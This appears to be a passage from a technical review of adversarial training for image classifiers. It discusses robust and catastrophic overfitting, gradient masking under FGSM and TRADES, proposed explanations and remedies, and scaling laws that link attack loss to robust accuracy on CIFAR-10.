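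The number of unlearnable images doesn't by itself predict how much a network overfits. Fewer images are too hard for larger networks, so larger networks should overfit less if these images were the only cause. But in experiments by Yu and colleagues, accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 5.9 points on ResNet-18 and by 6.0 points on a wide network of the same type as the one with only 1,559 unlearnable images. Larger networks can also memorise more easily, which may offset the advantage of having fewer unlearnable images.

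### Features shared between classes

Another explanation concerns the features a network uses rather than the images it memorises. Cars and trucks both have wheels, so a wheel helps rule out cats and frogs but not tell a car from a truck. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, call shared features like this cross-class features and argue that networks learn them early in training and later stop relying on them.

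To measure this, they calculated how much each feature in the network's last layer contributes to the score of the correct class, averaged over the attacked test images of that class. They then compared these contributions between classes, treating similar contributions as a sign of shared features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, the similarity increased until epoch 108, the most robust checkpoint, and was much lower by the end.

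Wei and colleagues also looked at a few images that the best checkpoint classified correctly under attack but the last one misclassified. On a picture of a car, the best checkpoint relied on the car as a whole, including a wheel, while the last relied only on the roof. These few selected images illustrate the idea but don't show how often this happens.

Minimising the training loss can make the network discard features that would help it on new images. Early in training, a wheel detector reduces the loss on cars because it lowers the relative scores of eight of the nine wrong classes, although it also raises the score for trucks. Once the loss is small, this increase in the truck score accounts for much of what remains, and the network can reduce the loss further by relying on features that only cars have. It then loses the wheel detector, which would have helped it to recognise new cars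 under attack.

This would explain why softer labels help. A label that gives a car some probability of being a truck doesn't penalize the network for using wheels, which trucks also have. When Wei and colleagues trained with knowledge distillation, the best and last checkpoints used shared features to a similar extent, and the network overfit less. Networks also stopped using more of the shared features at larger perturbation limits, where robust overfitting is more severe.

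The evidence so far is mostly correlational. Shared features and robustness decline together, but either decline could be a side effect of memorisation, which Wei and colleagues expect to happen at the same time. A more direct test would be to stop the network from dropping shared features without softening its labels, and see whether it still overfits.

Researchers still don't agree on an explanation. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists several other approaches, including analyses of how complex a robust classifier must be and how sensitive the training algorithm is to changes in its data. Robey and colleagues instead blame the use of cross-entropy in the attack.

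### Could overfitting explain the differences between PGD settings?

In the step-size experiment by Wang, Ma and colleagues, each model trained for a fixed 120 epochs. They compared losses on training images but accuracies on test images, so robust overfitting could have affected the result. Models trained with two different step sizes might have been equally robust at their peaks, with one declining further by the end. Since robust overfitting can lower robust accuracy by eight points, even a modest difference in its severity could produce a gap of a point or two between models with matching losses on the training images.

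This may not be the main explanation. The experiment used a small eight-layer network, and the standard version classified only 66% of clean test images correctly, which suggests it had limited capacity to memorise. The one TRADES run in which Rice and colleagues saw no robust overfitting also combined a smaller network with a short training schedule.

The direction of the difference is also a problem. Robust overfitting is milder when the attack has a smaller perturbation limit. If small steps weaken the attack in a similar way, the model trained with steps of $\epsilon/8$ should have overfitted less than the others and ended up relatively robust, but it was the least robust. This argument isn't conclusive, because an attack weakened by small steps may not behave like one with a smaller limit.

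Testing each model's robustness at every epoch would show whether overfitting explains the difference. If the $\epsilon/8$ model's best checkpoint was less robust than the other models' best checkpoints, overfitting could not be the whole explanation. If all the models reached the same peak robustness and diverged only afterward, the step size would have affected how they overfitted, and early stopping would remove the difference.

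## When the training attack stops finding adversarial examples

In catastrophic overfitting, the training attack stops finding adversarial examples, so the mismatch between attack loss and robustness is more extreme than in robust overfitting, where the attack still works. The loss under the training attack looks good and the model seems more resistant to that attack than ever, but an attack with more steps succeeds on nearly every image, including the training images.

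### The collapse of single-step training

The problem mostly affects training with single-step attacks, which researchers use to save computation. *Fast is better than free* (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 model with FGSM in about 12 minutes, while seven-step PGD took 69 minutes on the same hardware. FGSM training already had a reputation for producing models with no robustness to PGD. The paper traced this to what it called catastrophic overfitting, in which a reasonably robust model lost all its accuracy under PGD within an epoch or two.

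The table gives accuracy in per cent at a perturbation limit of 8/255. The PGD test used 50 steps and ten restarts.

| Training attack | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image, step of 8/255 | 85.18 | 0.00 |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14 | 38.86 |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 |
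| FGSM from a random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46 | 50.69 |

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) found in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that a random start, which had seemed to solve the problem as long as the step was not too large, only moves it to larger perturbation limits. FGSM training worked up to a limit of 9/255 with a random start, compared with 6/255 without one, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was again zero.

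They also disproved the original explanation that random starts help by making the perturbations more varied. They trained models with ten-step PGD but moved every pixel of the final perturbation to an edge of its range, which removed most of the variety. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. Random starts shorten the perturbation. With a step of 10/255, they reduce its average length to about that of plain FGSM with a step of 7/255. Training with plain FGSM at 7/255 gave 45.35% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60% with random starts.

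### Gradient masking and the loss of local linearity

FGSM relies on the loss being nearly linear within the allowed range around an image. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how linear the loss is with gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the gradients at an image and at a random point within that range. Gradient alignment is 1 if the loss is linear.

In one FGSM training run of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the average PGD loss on test images was at first never more than 5% above the FGSM loss, so the FGSM loss was a good estimate of the loss a stronger attack could reach. Around epoch 23, gradient alignment fell sharply. Accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

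An invented example shows how both can happen at once. Suppose an attack moves an image in the direction of the gradient's signs, and the loss changes with distance as follows.

| Distance, in units of 1/255 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss before the collapse | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Loss after the collapse | 0.3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Before the collapse, FGSM moves straight to 8 and finds the highest loss. Afterwards it still moves to 8, but the loss there is only 0.2, while PGD with steps of 2 reaches the high losses at 2 and 4. Because the weight update uses only the point at 8, training doesn't correct the errors closer to the original image. This is a form of gradient masking, because the gradient at the original image no longer leads the training attack to existing adversarial examples.

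*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) had already described this state as a degenerate minimum of the training objective. In an image classifier trained against a single-step attack, the attack's approximation ratio, which measures how well it solves the inner maximisation, fell to 7%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the same collapse even in a network with one convolutional layer and only a few filters.

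### A collapse recorded every 100 batches

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255 and saved the weights every 100 batches to track how they changed. All three runs collapsed between epochs 19 and 21. The table compares two successive checkpoints.

| Measurement | Before the collapse | 100 batches later |
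|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between the directions of the training attack and PGD | 0.82 | 0.00 |

Pan also saved a running average of the weights, updated after each batch to 99.95% of the old average plus 0.05% of the current weights. The averaged model kept an accuracy of 44–46% under PGD throughout the collapse. This is unsurprising over so short a period, since the last 100 batches make up only about 5% of the average. Published training curves for other runs are more informative. In seven of 11 CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed, the averaged model never collapsed, and in the other four it collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later. On CIFAR-100, the averaged model eventually collapsed in all nine runs for which Pan could recover the curves.

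Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the training attack at each point. Pan did this for 12 pairs of checkpoints, six from before the collapse and six from after. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along every path. On the paths that ended at collapsed weights, accuracy under PGD fell by 69–77% of its starting value, with most of the drop beginning 60–80% of the way along.

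### Blind directions

Pan calls a direction $v$ in the space of weights blind if moving along it barely changes the training attack's loss $L$ but greatly changes the robust accuracy $R$:

$$|L(w+\alpha v)-L(w)| \le a\,\alpha, \qquad |R(w+\alpha v)-R(w)| \ge b\,\alpha, \qquad b \gg a$$

Gradient descent moves the weights only in directions where the loss has a slope. If the loss is nearly flat along $v$, training does almost nothing to bring the weights back once they have drifted that way. Pan concludes that the model collapses because its weights have drifted off a plateau, not because it has found a better minimum.

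The path experiment is good evidence that the training loss doesn't reliably reveal a collapse. But the loss may be less flat than the 7.5% figure suggests. Pan's training used label smoothing of 0.4, which by the usual formula keeps the loss above 1.44 even for a perfect model, while a model that assigns equal probability to all ten classes has a loss of 2.30. At a loss of 1.8, a 7.5% change would be about a sixth of the range between those two values. It is also odd that the loss barely improved, since accuracy under FGSM rises at the collapse.

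A flat loss also can't explain why the weights leave. If they were drifting at random, the collapse probably wouldn't happen at almost the same epoch in three runs. Pan acknowledges that the drift in plain FGSM training has a persistent bias, so something is pushing the weights in that direction.

The argument about averaging has a similar gap. Pan claims that, without such a bias, the squared displacement of the weights grows in proportion to the number of updates $T$, while that of their average shrinks as $1/T$. These rates belong to different kinds of movement. If the weights follow a random walk, the squared displacement of their average also grows in proportion to $T$, at about a third of the rate. If the weights fluctuate around a fixed point, their average settles down, but the weights don't keep moving further away. The average's slow response is still useful in practice, but the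 argument doesn't guarantee that the averaged weights stay robust.

### Which images fail first

Accuracy under PGD fell over about 75 batches, but some images failed earlier. Pan attacked the same 1,000 validation images from the same starting points at every checkpoint, and counted an image as failed once the attack succeeded at three checkpoints in a row. Of the images that were robust at the start, 16% failed at least 100 batches before the median image.

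The early failures had smaller logit margins on the clean image, with a median of 1.02 against 1.62 for the others. Images failed in a similar order in a separately trained model, with a rank correlation of 0.48. Images near the decision boundary would fail first in almost any gradual loss of robustness, so this doesn't favour Pan's explanation over others. The early failures do show that the collapse is less abrupt than the average accuracy suggests, although Pan could not use them to detect it sooner.

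### Resetting the weights to their average

Pan's method measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images after each epoch. If accuracy is more than eight points below its best value, the method replaces the weights with their running average. The drop never exceeded 6.5 points in healthy runs and was at least 9.6 points in the first epoch of every collapse. In one run, a threshold of eight points led to a final accuracy of 50.61% under AutoAttack. A threshold of ten delayed the reset by one epoch, by which time the average had already deteriorated, and the final accuracy was 7.94%.

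The resets are added to a single-step method that also penalises differences between the model's outputs on clean and attacked images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, and none did with them. Average accuracy under AutoAttack with resets was 50.45%, about the same as the 50.49% for multi-step PGD training with averaged weights.

This is weaker evidence for the resets than it seems, because only one of the four runs triggered any. The other seed that had collapsed without resets did not collapse this time, even though it triggered none, and Pan notes that small changes to the code can change which runs collapse. Pan also calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. Better evidence comes from a control in which Pan reset the weights at a fixed epoch, just before the known collapse, and the model reached 49.99%.

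The method doesn't work for plain FGSM training, where the average drifts along with the weights. The resets gave only 38.34% there, no better than using the averaged model alone.

### Gradient cosine as a warning sign

The cosine between the directions of the training attack and PGD gives some warning that accuracy under PGD is about to drop. In Pan's runs, it fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200–300 batches before the drop. Checking once per epoch can easily miss a decline this short.

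Teymourian and colleagues propose a version called PertAlign that requires less computation. It compares the input gradient that the attack uses with the input gradient at the finished adversarial example. Training already computes the first gradient, and computing the second during the weight update adds almost no work. In one FGSM run, PertAlign began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM accuracy and PGD accuracy visibly diverged.

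A weak multi-step attack is a less reliable check. After the collapse in Pan's runs, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%, while ten-step PGD fooled the model on most images. Three steps of 2/255 may be too few to get past the distorted region around the image.

The cosine can also miss a collapse. It was correctly low, at 0.055, for one collapsed model that had 43.2% accuracy under ten-step PGD on validation images but only 7.5% under AutoAttack. Another had a healthy cosine of 0.854 and a validation accuracy of 59.2%, but its test accuracy was only 25.6% under 50-step PGD. Pan suggests that the second model had memorised the validation distribution, but training never used the validation images and the two accuracies come from attacks of different lengths, so the cause remains unclear. However, the model's clean accuracy was suspiciously high, at 92.6% compared with about 80% for the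 healthy models.

### Other explanations and remedies

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, blame gradients that are concentrated in a few pixels. FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount, however small its gradient. They measure concentration with a participation ratio, which estimates how many of the $d$ pixel values contribute meaningfully to the gradient $g$, and relate it to the angle $\theta$ between the gradient and its signs:

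$$\mathrm{PR}_1 = \left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2, \qquad \cos\theta = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{PR}_1}{d}}$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. The cosine between the FGSM perturbation and the gradient is 1 if the gradient is equally large in all of them, but only 0.18 if it is confined to 100 of them, in which case most of the perturbation is not in the gradient's direction.

The participation ratio and the entropy gap both dropped sharply when training collapsed. The entropy gap compares two averages of how the gradient is distributed across pixels. It is zero for an evenly spread gradient and should normally grow as the gradient becomes concentrated, so its drop is puzzling. The two measures may be responding to different pixels, since the gap is very sensitive to the smallest gradients and the participation ratio depends mainly on the largest.

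Their remedy makes smaller changes to pixels with small gradients, and adjusts how much smaller for each image. On ImageNet at 6/255, it gave 19.79% accuracy under PGD, compared with 0.08% for FGSM training and 17.12% for a method that adds noise. But the remedy also shortens the perturbation, so the improvement doesn't show that concentrated gradients cause the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that shortening the perturbation could prevent a collapse by itself.

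*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a collapsed model to one with a backdoor, which responds to a hidden trigger in its input. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation can contain a pattern that identifies the class. The paper argues that the model learns to detect this pattern through a separate pathway, which would explain why an attack can make images easier to classify. One of the paper's collapsed CIFAR-100 models correctly classified 39.40% of clean images and 47.41% of images altered by FGSM.

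To test the idea, they added a training penalty on perturbations that resemble the average perturbation for their class. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, this prevented the collapse and raised final accuracy under ten-step PGD from zero to 33.99%. Penalising unusually large weights also worked. Retraining on clean images for one epoch undid a collapse, but they warn that the collapse tends to return. The explanation fits less well with their observation that perturbations for different classes were easy to tell apart before the collapse but overlapped afterwards, since a class-specific trigger should keep them distinct. They suggest that the trigger makes up only a small part of the perturbation.

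Teymourian and colleagues think the model overfits to a fixed perturbation size, as in the invented example where the loss is low at a distance of 8 but high at 4. Their method, SORA, uses changes in the gradient to estimate the curvature of the loss, shortens the attack's steps when the curvature is high, and varies the step size randomly between pixels. On PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, SORA reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 0.42% for FGSM training and about 1.9% for two newer single-step methods.

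Removing the random variation on that dataset lowered accuracy under PGD only from 45.56% to 45.35%, while removing the adaptive step size lowered it to 17.23%. This agrees with the earlier finding that variety matters less than it seems. On CIFAR-10, however, SORA used its largest allowed step size for almost all of training, so adapting the step size can't explain its success there.

Wei and colleagues add that collapsed models almost completely stop using features shared between classes. The collapse could easily cause this, because a model that can recognise the perturbation has less need for features of the object.

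These explanations are compatible. A model could learn to recognise the perturbation by making the loss more curved around each image, with little effect on the training loss. Measuring the participation ratio, PertAlign, class patterns and weights every few batches in the same run would show which changes first.

### TRADES can fail in a similar way

Multi-step training can also produce gradient masking. Li and colleagues studied TRADES, which trains on the following loss:

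$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\,\max_{\delta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy on the clean image. The second measures how much an attack can change the model's predicted probabilities, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The attack takes ten steps and doesn't use the correct label. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-100 at 8/255 with $\beta = 3$, changing only the random seed. The table compares two of these models, with accuracy in per cent.

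| Model | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 53.63 | 24.41 | 24.26 | 20.27 |
| Unstable | 55.93 | 28.72 | 12.15 | 10.42 |

Anyone choosing between these models by PGD accuracy would pick the unstable one, which is about half as robust under AutoAttack. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so its much greater success on the unstable model is strong evidence of gradient masking.

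A run counted as unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack. With $\beta = 3$, all ten runs with batches of 128 images were unstable, compared with seven of ten with 256 and none with 512. At $\beta = 1$, every CIFAR-100 run was unstable, while at $\beta = 6$ only one in 30 was. A lower learning rate also reduced instability. On CIFAR-10, only one of 18 runs was unstable.

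Most of these runs kept the learning rate constant, which makes the results less representative of normal practice. When Li and colleagues reduced the learning rate during training, none of the three runs at $\beta = 3$ was unstable, but all three at $\beta = 1$ were still unstable, averaging 28.80% accuracy under PGD and 4.82% under AutoAttack.

When a run became unstable, FOSC jumped, the gradient's signs agreed less from one attack step to the next, and in some epochs the model classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones. Higher accuracy on attacked images is the easiest of these changes to check, because it needs only two accuracies from the training log. It also appears in catastrophic overfitting.

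Some runs recovered without help. In one, FOSC fell almost to zero in the same epoch that clean training accuracy dropped slightly. Li and colleagues attribute this to a difficult batch that caused a large weight update. They imitated the effect by adding random noise to the first ten batches of an epoch whenever FOSC had been too high in the previous one. Average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.92% to 19.99% on the same seeds, close to the 20.09% of stable runs. Accuracy under PGD fell from 27.63% to 24.50%, so anyone measuring only PGD accuracy would have concluded that the noise reduced robustness.

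### Ordinary PGD training

Standard PGD training attacks the correct label with several steps, and its attack usually keeps finding adversarial examples. In five runs by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, FGSM training ended with no robustness, while ten-step PGD training reached 50.48% accuracy under a 50-step attack, with a spread of 0.20 points. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) compared the average losses under FGSM and PGD attacks for wide CIFAR-10 networks. The two losses were close both early and late in PGD training, but a large gap opened up during FGSM training.

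The mismatch in ordinary PGD training is therefore milder, because the loss still comes from an attack that works. Wang, Ma and colleagues trained with at least ten steps, so gradient masking as severe as in a collapsed model is unlikely to explain their step-size result. But ten steps don't always prevent masking, as the TRADES runs show, so it would be worth running Square Attack on Wang, Ma and colleagues' $\epsilon/8$ and $\epsilon/4$ models. If it found many more errors than PGD on either model, gradient masking could have distorted the comparison.

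## Large-scale studies in which held-out loss predicts robustness

Attack loss can predict robustness very well when researchers measure it on test images and attack every model in the same way. The best evidence comes from Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained wide networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10. Among the models trained on their best images, a linear fit on loss explained 98% of the variation in robust accuracy (R² = 0.98).

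The researchers trained every model with the TRADES loss against ten PGD steps of 2/255 each, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The images came from seven generators whose Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) ranged from 1.65 to 35.54. FID is a measure of image quality that is lower when generated images are statistically closer to real ones.

To measure the loss, the researchers attacked the CIFAR-10 test images with 40 steps of PGD on Carlini and Wagner's margin-based loss. They then recorded the TRADES loss, with a weight of five on its attack term. The attack therefore maximised a different loss from the one they recorded, and the clean part of the recorded loss doesn't depend on the attack.

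### The scaling formula

Bartoldson and colleagues predicted this loss from the number of weights $N$, the number of training images $D$ and the FID. With their fitted constants, the formula is:

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

The first term is the loss that a larger model can remove, and doubling the number of weights reduces it by about 15%. The second term is the loss that more images can remove, and doubling the number of images also reduces it by about 15%. The third term is a floor that remains however large the model and dataset become. Lower-quality images raise the floor and shrink the second term, so adding more of them helps less.

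For the largest model and dataset with the best images, the three terms are 0.06, 0.11 and 0.56, which sum to 0.73. Doubling the number of images again would lower the loss by only 0.016. Perfect synthetic images, with an FID of zero, would lower the floor to 0.48.

### Converting loss to accuracy

The conversion is a linear regression:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

A loss of 0.73 corresponds to an accuracy of 71%, and each reduction of 0.01 adds 0.75 percentage points. The regression included each model only at the points in training where its loss reached a minimum, so it doesn't show whether the relation holds under overfitting. Loss and accuracy were also measured on the same attacked test images, so the regression line converts one measure of an attack's success into another, which is easier than predicting the result of a different attack. Accuracy under AutoAttack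 tends to be about one point lower.

The paper gives the R² but not the typical error in percentage points, which can be roughly estimated from the scaling formula. For models trained on the best images, the formula gives losses between 0.94 and 0.73, or accuracies between about 56% and 71%. If those accuracies have a standard deviation of four points, an R² of 0.98 implies a typical error of about 0.6 points. That is easily small enough to tell a 60% model from a 65% one, but too large to rank two models half a point apart.

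The same line can't hold at every loss, because it gives accuracies above 100% for losses below 0.34. It also relies on a stable balance between the two parts of the TRADES loss. A model with a clean loss of 0.20 and a change term of 0.10 has the same total loss, 0.70, as a model with a clean loss of 0.45 and a change term of 0.05, so we can't tell from the total which is more robust. The relation probably holds as well as it does because all the models used the same weighting.

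### How well the predictions held up

The researchers fitted the basic formula to 40 training runs on the best images, then fitted the two quality exponents to runs on three other datasets. The formula then predicted the losses on two held-out datasets. One, with an FID of 1.76, was an easy test because it was close in quality to datasets in the fit. The other, with an FID of 14.26, was harder because the worst dataset in the fit had an FID of 6.79. The formula fitted poorly when the researchers included the worst dataset of all, so they needed a more complex version to cover it.

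They also left out models with fewer than 100 million weights trained on more than 10 million good images, because small models underfit and had higher losses than predicted. Including those runs barely changed the constants.

A more practical test of the formulas was to train new models at the sizes they recommended. By the formulas, the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for its training budget. A model with 79 million weights and the same budget reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, up from the older model's 70.69%. The largest new model, with 366 million weights and about 500 million training examples, reached 73.71%.

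That model is larger than any used in the fit and was trained on five times as much data. Putting its size and data into the formula gives a loss of about 0.70 and an accuracy of 73.6% under the 40-step attack, or roughly 72.6% under AutoAttack. The prediction is about one percentage point too low, which may be partly because the researchers mixed real CIFAR-10 images into the training data.

Predictions much further out are less certain. The predicted ceiling near 90% comes from converting a loss floor of 0.48 to an accuracy of 89.8%. But the models used to fit the conversion probably had losses of 0.73 or more, so this extrapolates far beyond the data. The more complex formula has a floor of 0.52, which converts to 87%.

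The three fitting methods also disagree more than their losses suggest. For training with $10^{25}$ operations on images with an FID of 1.76, they predict losses of 0.50, 0.61 and 0.63. The conversion turns these into accuracies of 88%, 80% and 79%, although the paper describes the three methods as giving similar results.

A small human study gives some independent support for a ceiling. Three members of the research team tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best model. Assuming they would have classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. Some of the attacked images no longer looked like their original class, so no classifier could be expected to get them right. The match with the formula is encouraging, but three people from one team are too few to establish the ceiling to within a percentage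 point. Reaching human performance by scale alone would take about $10^{30}$ operations by the paper's estimate, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time.

### The current CIFAR-10 record

In April 2026, RobustBench still ranked the 73.71% model first. Bunzel lists 75.28% as the leaderboard's highest accuracy under AutoAttack. That figure belongs to a modified version of the same model, called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. An attack adapted to this change reduced its accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified model's.

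The leaderboard has no models published after 2024, and at least one newer result is higher. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. It reached 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean images. The AutoAttack figure appears to be the highest CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 that no stronger attack has lowered, although nobody seems to have tried an attack designed for this model.

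### Other scaling studies

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 CIFAR-10 models and varied the recipe as well as the scale. They changed the loss function, the activation function, the number of attack steps (from one to ten), weight averaging and the use of synthetic data. They then took the best model at each level of compute and fitted AutoAttack accuracy directly to compute, without using the loss:

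$$\text{accuracy} = C\,(\text{compute})^{0.01}$$

The R² was 0.76. The exponent is so small that a hundred times as much compute multiplies accuracy by only 1.05, for example from 57% to 60%. The two studies fitted different quantities on different sets of models, so the lower R² doesn't show that loss is a better predictor than compute.

Their second analysis predicted AutoAttack accuracy from the recipe and the number of weights alone. The predictions were close for configurations not used in the fit. The most useful inputs were synthetic data, the choice between PGD and TRADES, and model size. The choice of loss function and weight averaging made a large difference to robustness without synthetic data, but a smaller one with it. This may be one reason the models of Bartoldson and colleagues, which all had plenty of synthetic data, follow such a regular pattern.

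Debenedetti and colleagues also tried to reproduce a published model that had reached 63.58%. Their version, with the same stated settings, reached 59.92%. This 3.7-point gap is larger than many of the differences researchers try to explain, and a formula based on size and data would predict no gap. The test loss might have revealed it, but the paper doesn't report losses.

Later work also finds that the training recipe affects robustness at a fixed scale. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) trained classifiers to match the image generator's internal features as well as the labels, which improved robustness with 1, 20 and 50 million synthetic images. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the loss could oscillate during large-scale training on ImageNet and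 lead to overfitting, so more data doesn't always produce the smooth curves seen on CIFAR-10.

Scaling patterns also appear outside image classification. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) studied search systems that represent queries and documents as vectors. Their robustness followed a smooth scaling law after adversarial training but fit one poorly without it.

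*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) is more relevant to the choice of training attack. It trained language models of several sizes to detect spam and measured how much adversarial training each needed before a strong attack succeeded at most 10% of the time. The compute required grew as $N^{0.60}$, more slowly than pretraining compute, so larger models needed a smaller fraction of their pretraining compute. But when the models trained against a weaker attack that used random tokens, no model reached the target, regardless of size. The study measures attack success rather than loss, so it can't show whether the loss would have predicted this failure.

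### Differences from last-epoch training loss

The step-size experiment of Wang, Ma and colleagues, in which models with matching losses differed in robustness, measured almost everything differently.

| | Bartoldson and colleagues | Wang, Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images used for the loss | Test images | Training images |
| Attack used for the loss | The same 40-step attack for every model | Each model's own training attack |
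| Images used for accuracy | The same attacked test images as the loss | Test images under several attacks |
| Training attack | The same for every model | Varied in step size or number of steps |
| Repetition of training images | Most seen once | Each seen about 120 times |
| Point in training | Lowest test loss | Last epoch |

The use of test images is probably the most important difference when models train for a long time on the same data, because robust overfitting then widens the gap between training and test loss. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) also describes this effect.

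Repetition matters for the same reason. If a model sees each image only once, its loss on a new batch is close to a held-out loss, because it has had no chance to memorise those images. Wu, Song and colleagues trained the same transformer for 1,000 epochs with different proportions of real and synthetic images. With only the 50,000 real images, each seen about 1,000 times, accuracy under 40-step PGD was 56.85%. With only synthetic images, each seen about once, it was 73.56%. They did not record the training losses, so this comparison doesn't show how far repetition separates training loss from robustness. Moderate repetition seems to do little harm, since their record model saw each synthetic image about eight times and they used its last checkpoint.

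Evaluating every model with the same attack removes the problem of training attacks that miss high losses by different amounts, but recipes can still differ in how confident their models are. In the transformer results, changing the label smoothing from 0 to 0.4 moved AutoAttack accuracy only between 70.52% and 71.07%. But a model that exactly matches labels smoothed by 0.4 gives the correct class a probability of 0.64, so its clean loss is 0.45 even when every prediction is right. Without smoothing, that loss could be near zero. On the line fitted by Bartoldson and colleagues, an extra 0.45 would mean a drop of more than 30 points. Less confident predictions should also change less under attack, which would offset part of the increase, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel. A line fitted to one recipe shouldn't be used on another without checking it.

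The large study also did not vary the training attack, and changing that attack is what produced the mismatch in the small study. It provides strong evidence about models that differ in size and data, but little about models trained with different attack step sizes. No study found so far varies these conditions one at a time while recording both loss and robustness.

With the scaling setup, researchers could fairly easily fix the model size and the data, train with several attack step sizes, and check whether the models still fall on the line that converts test loss to robust accuracy.
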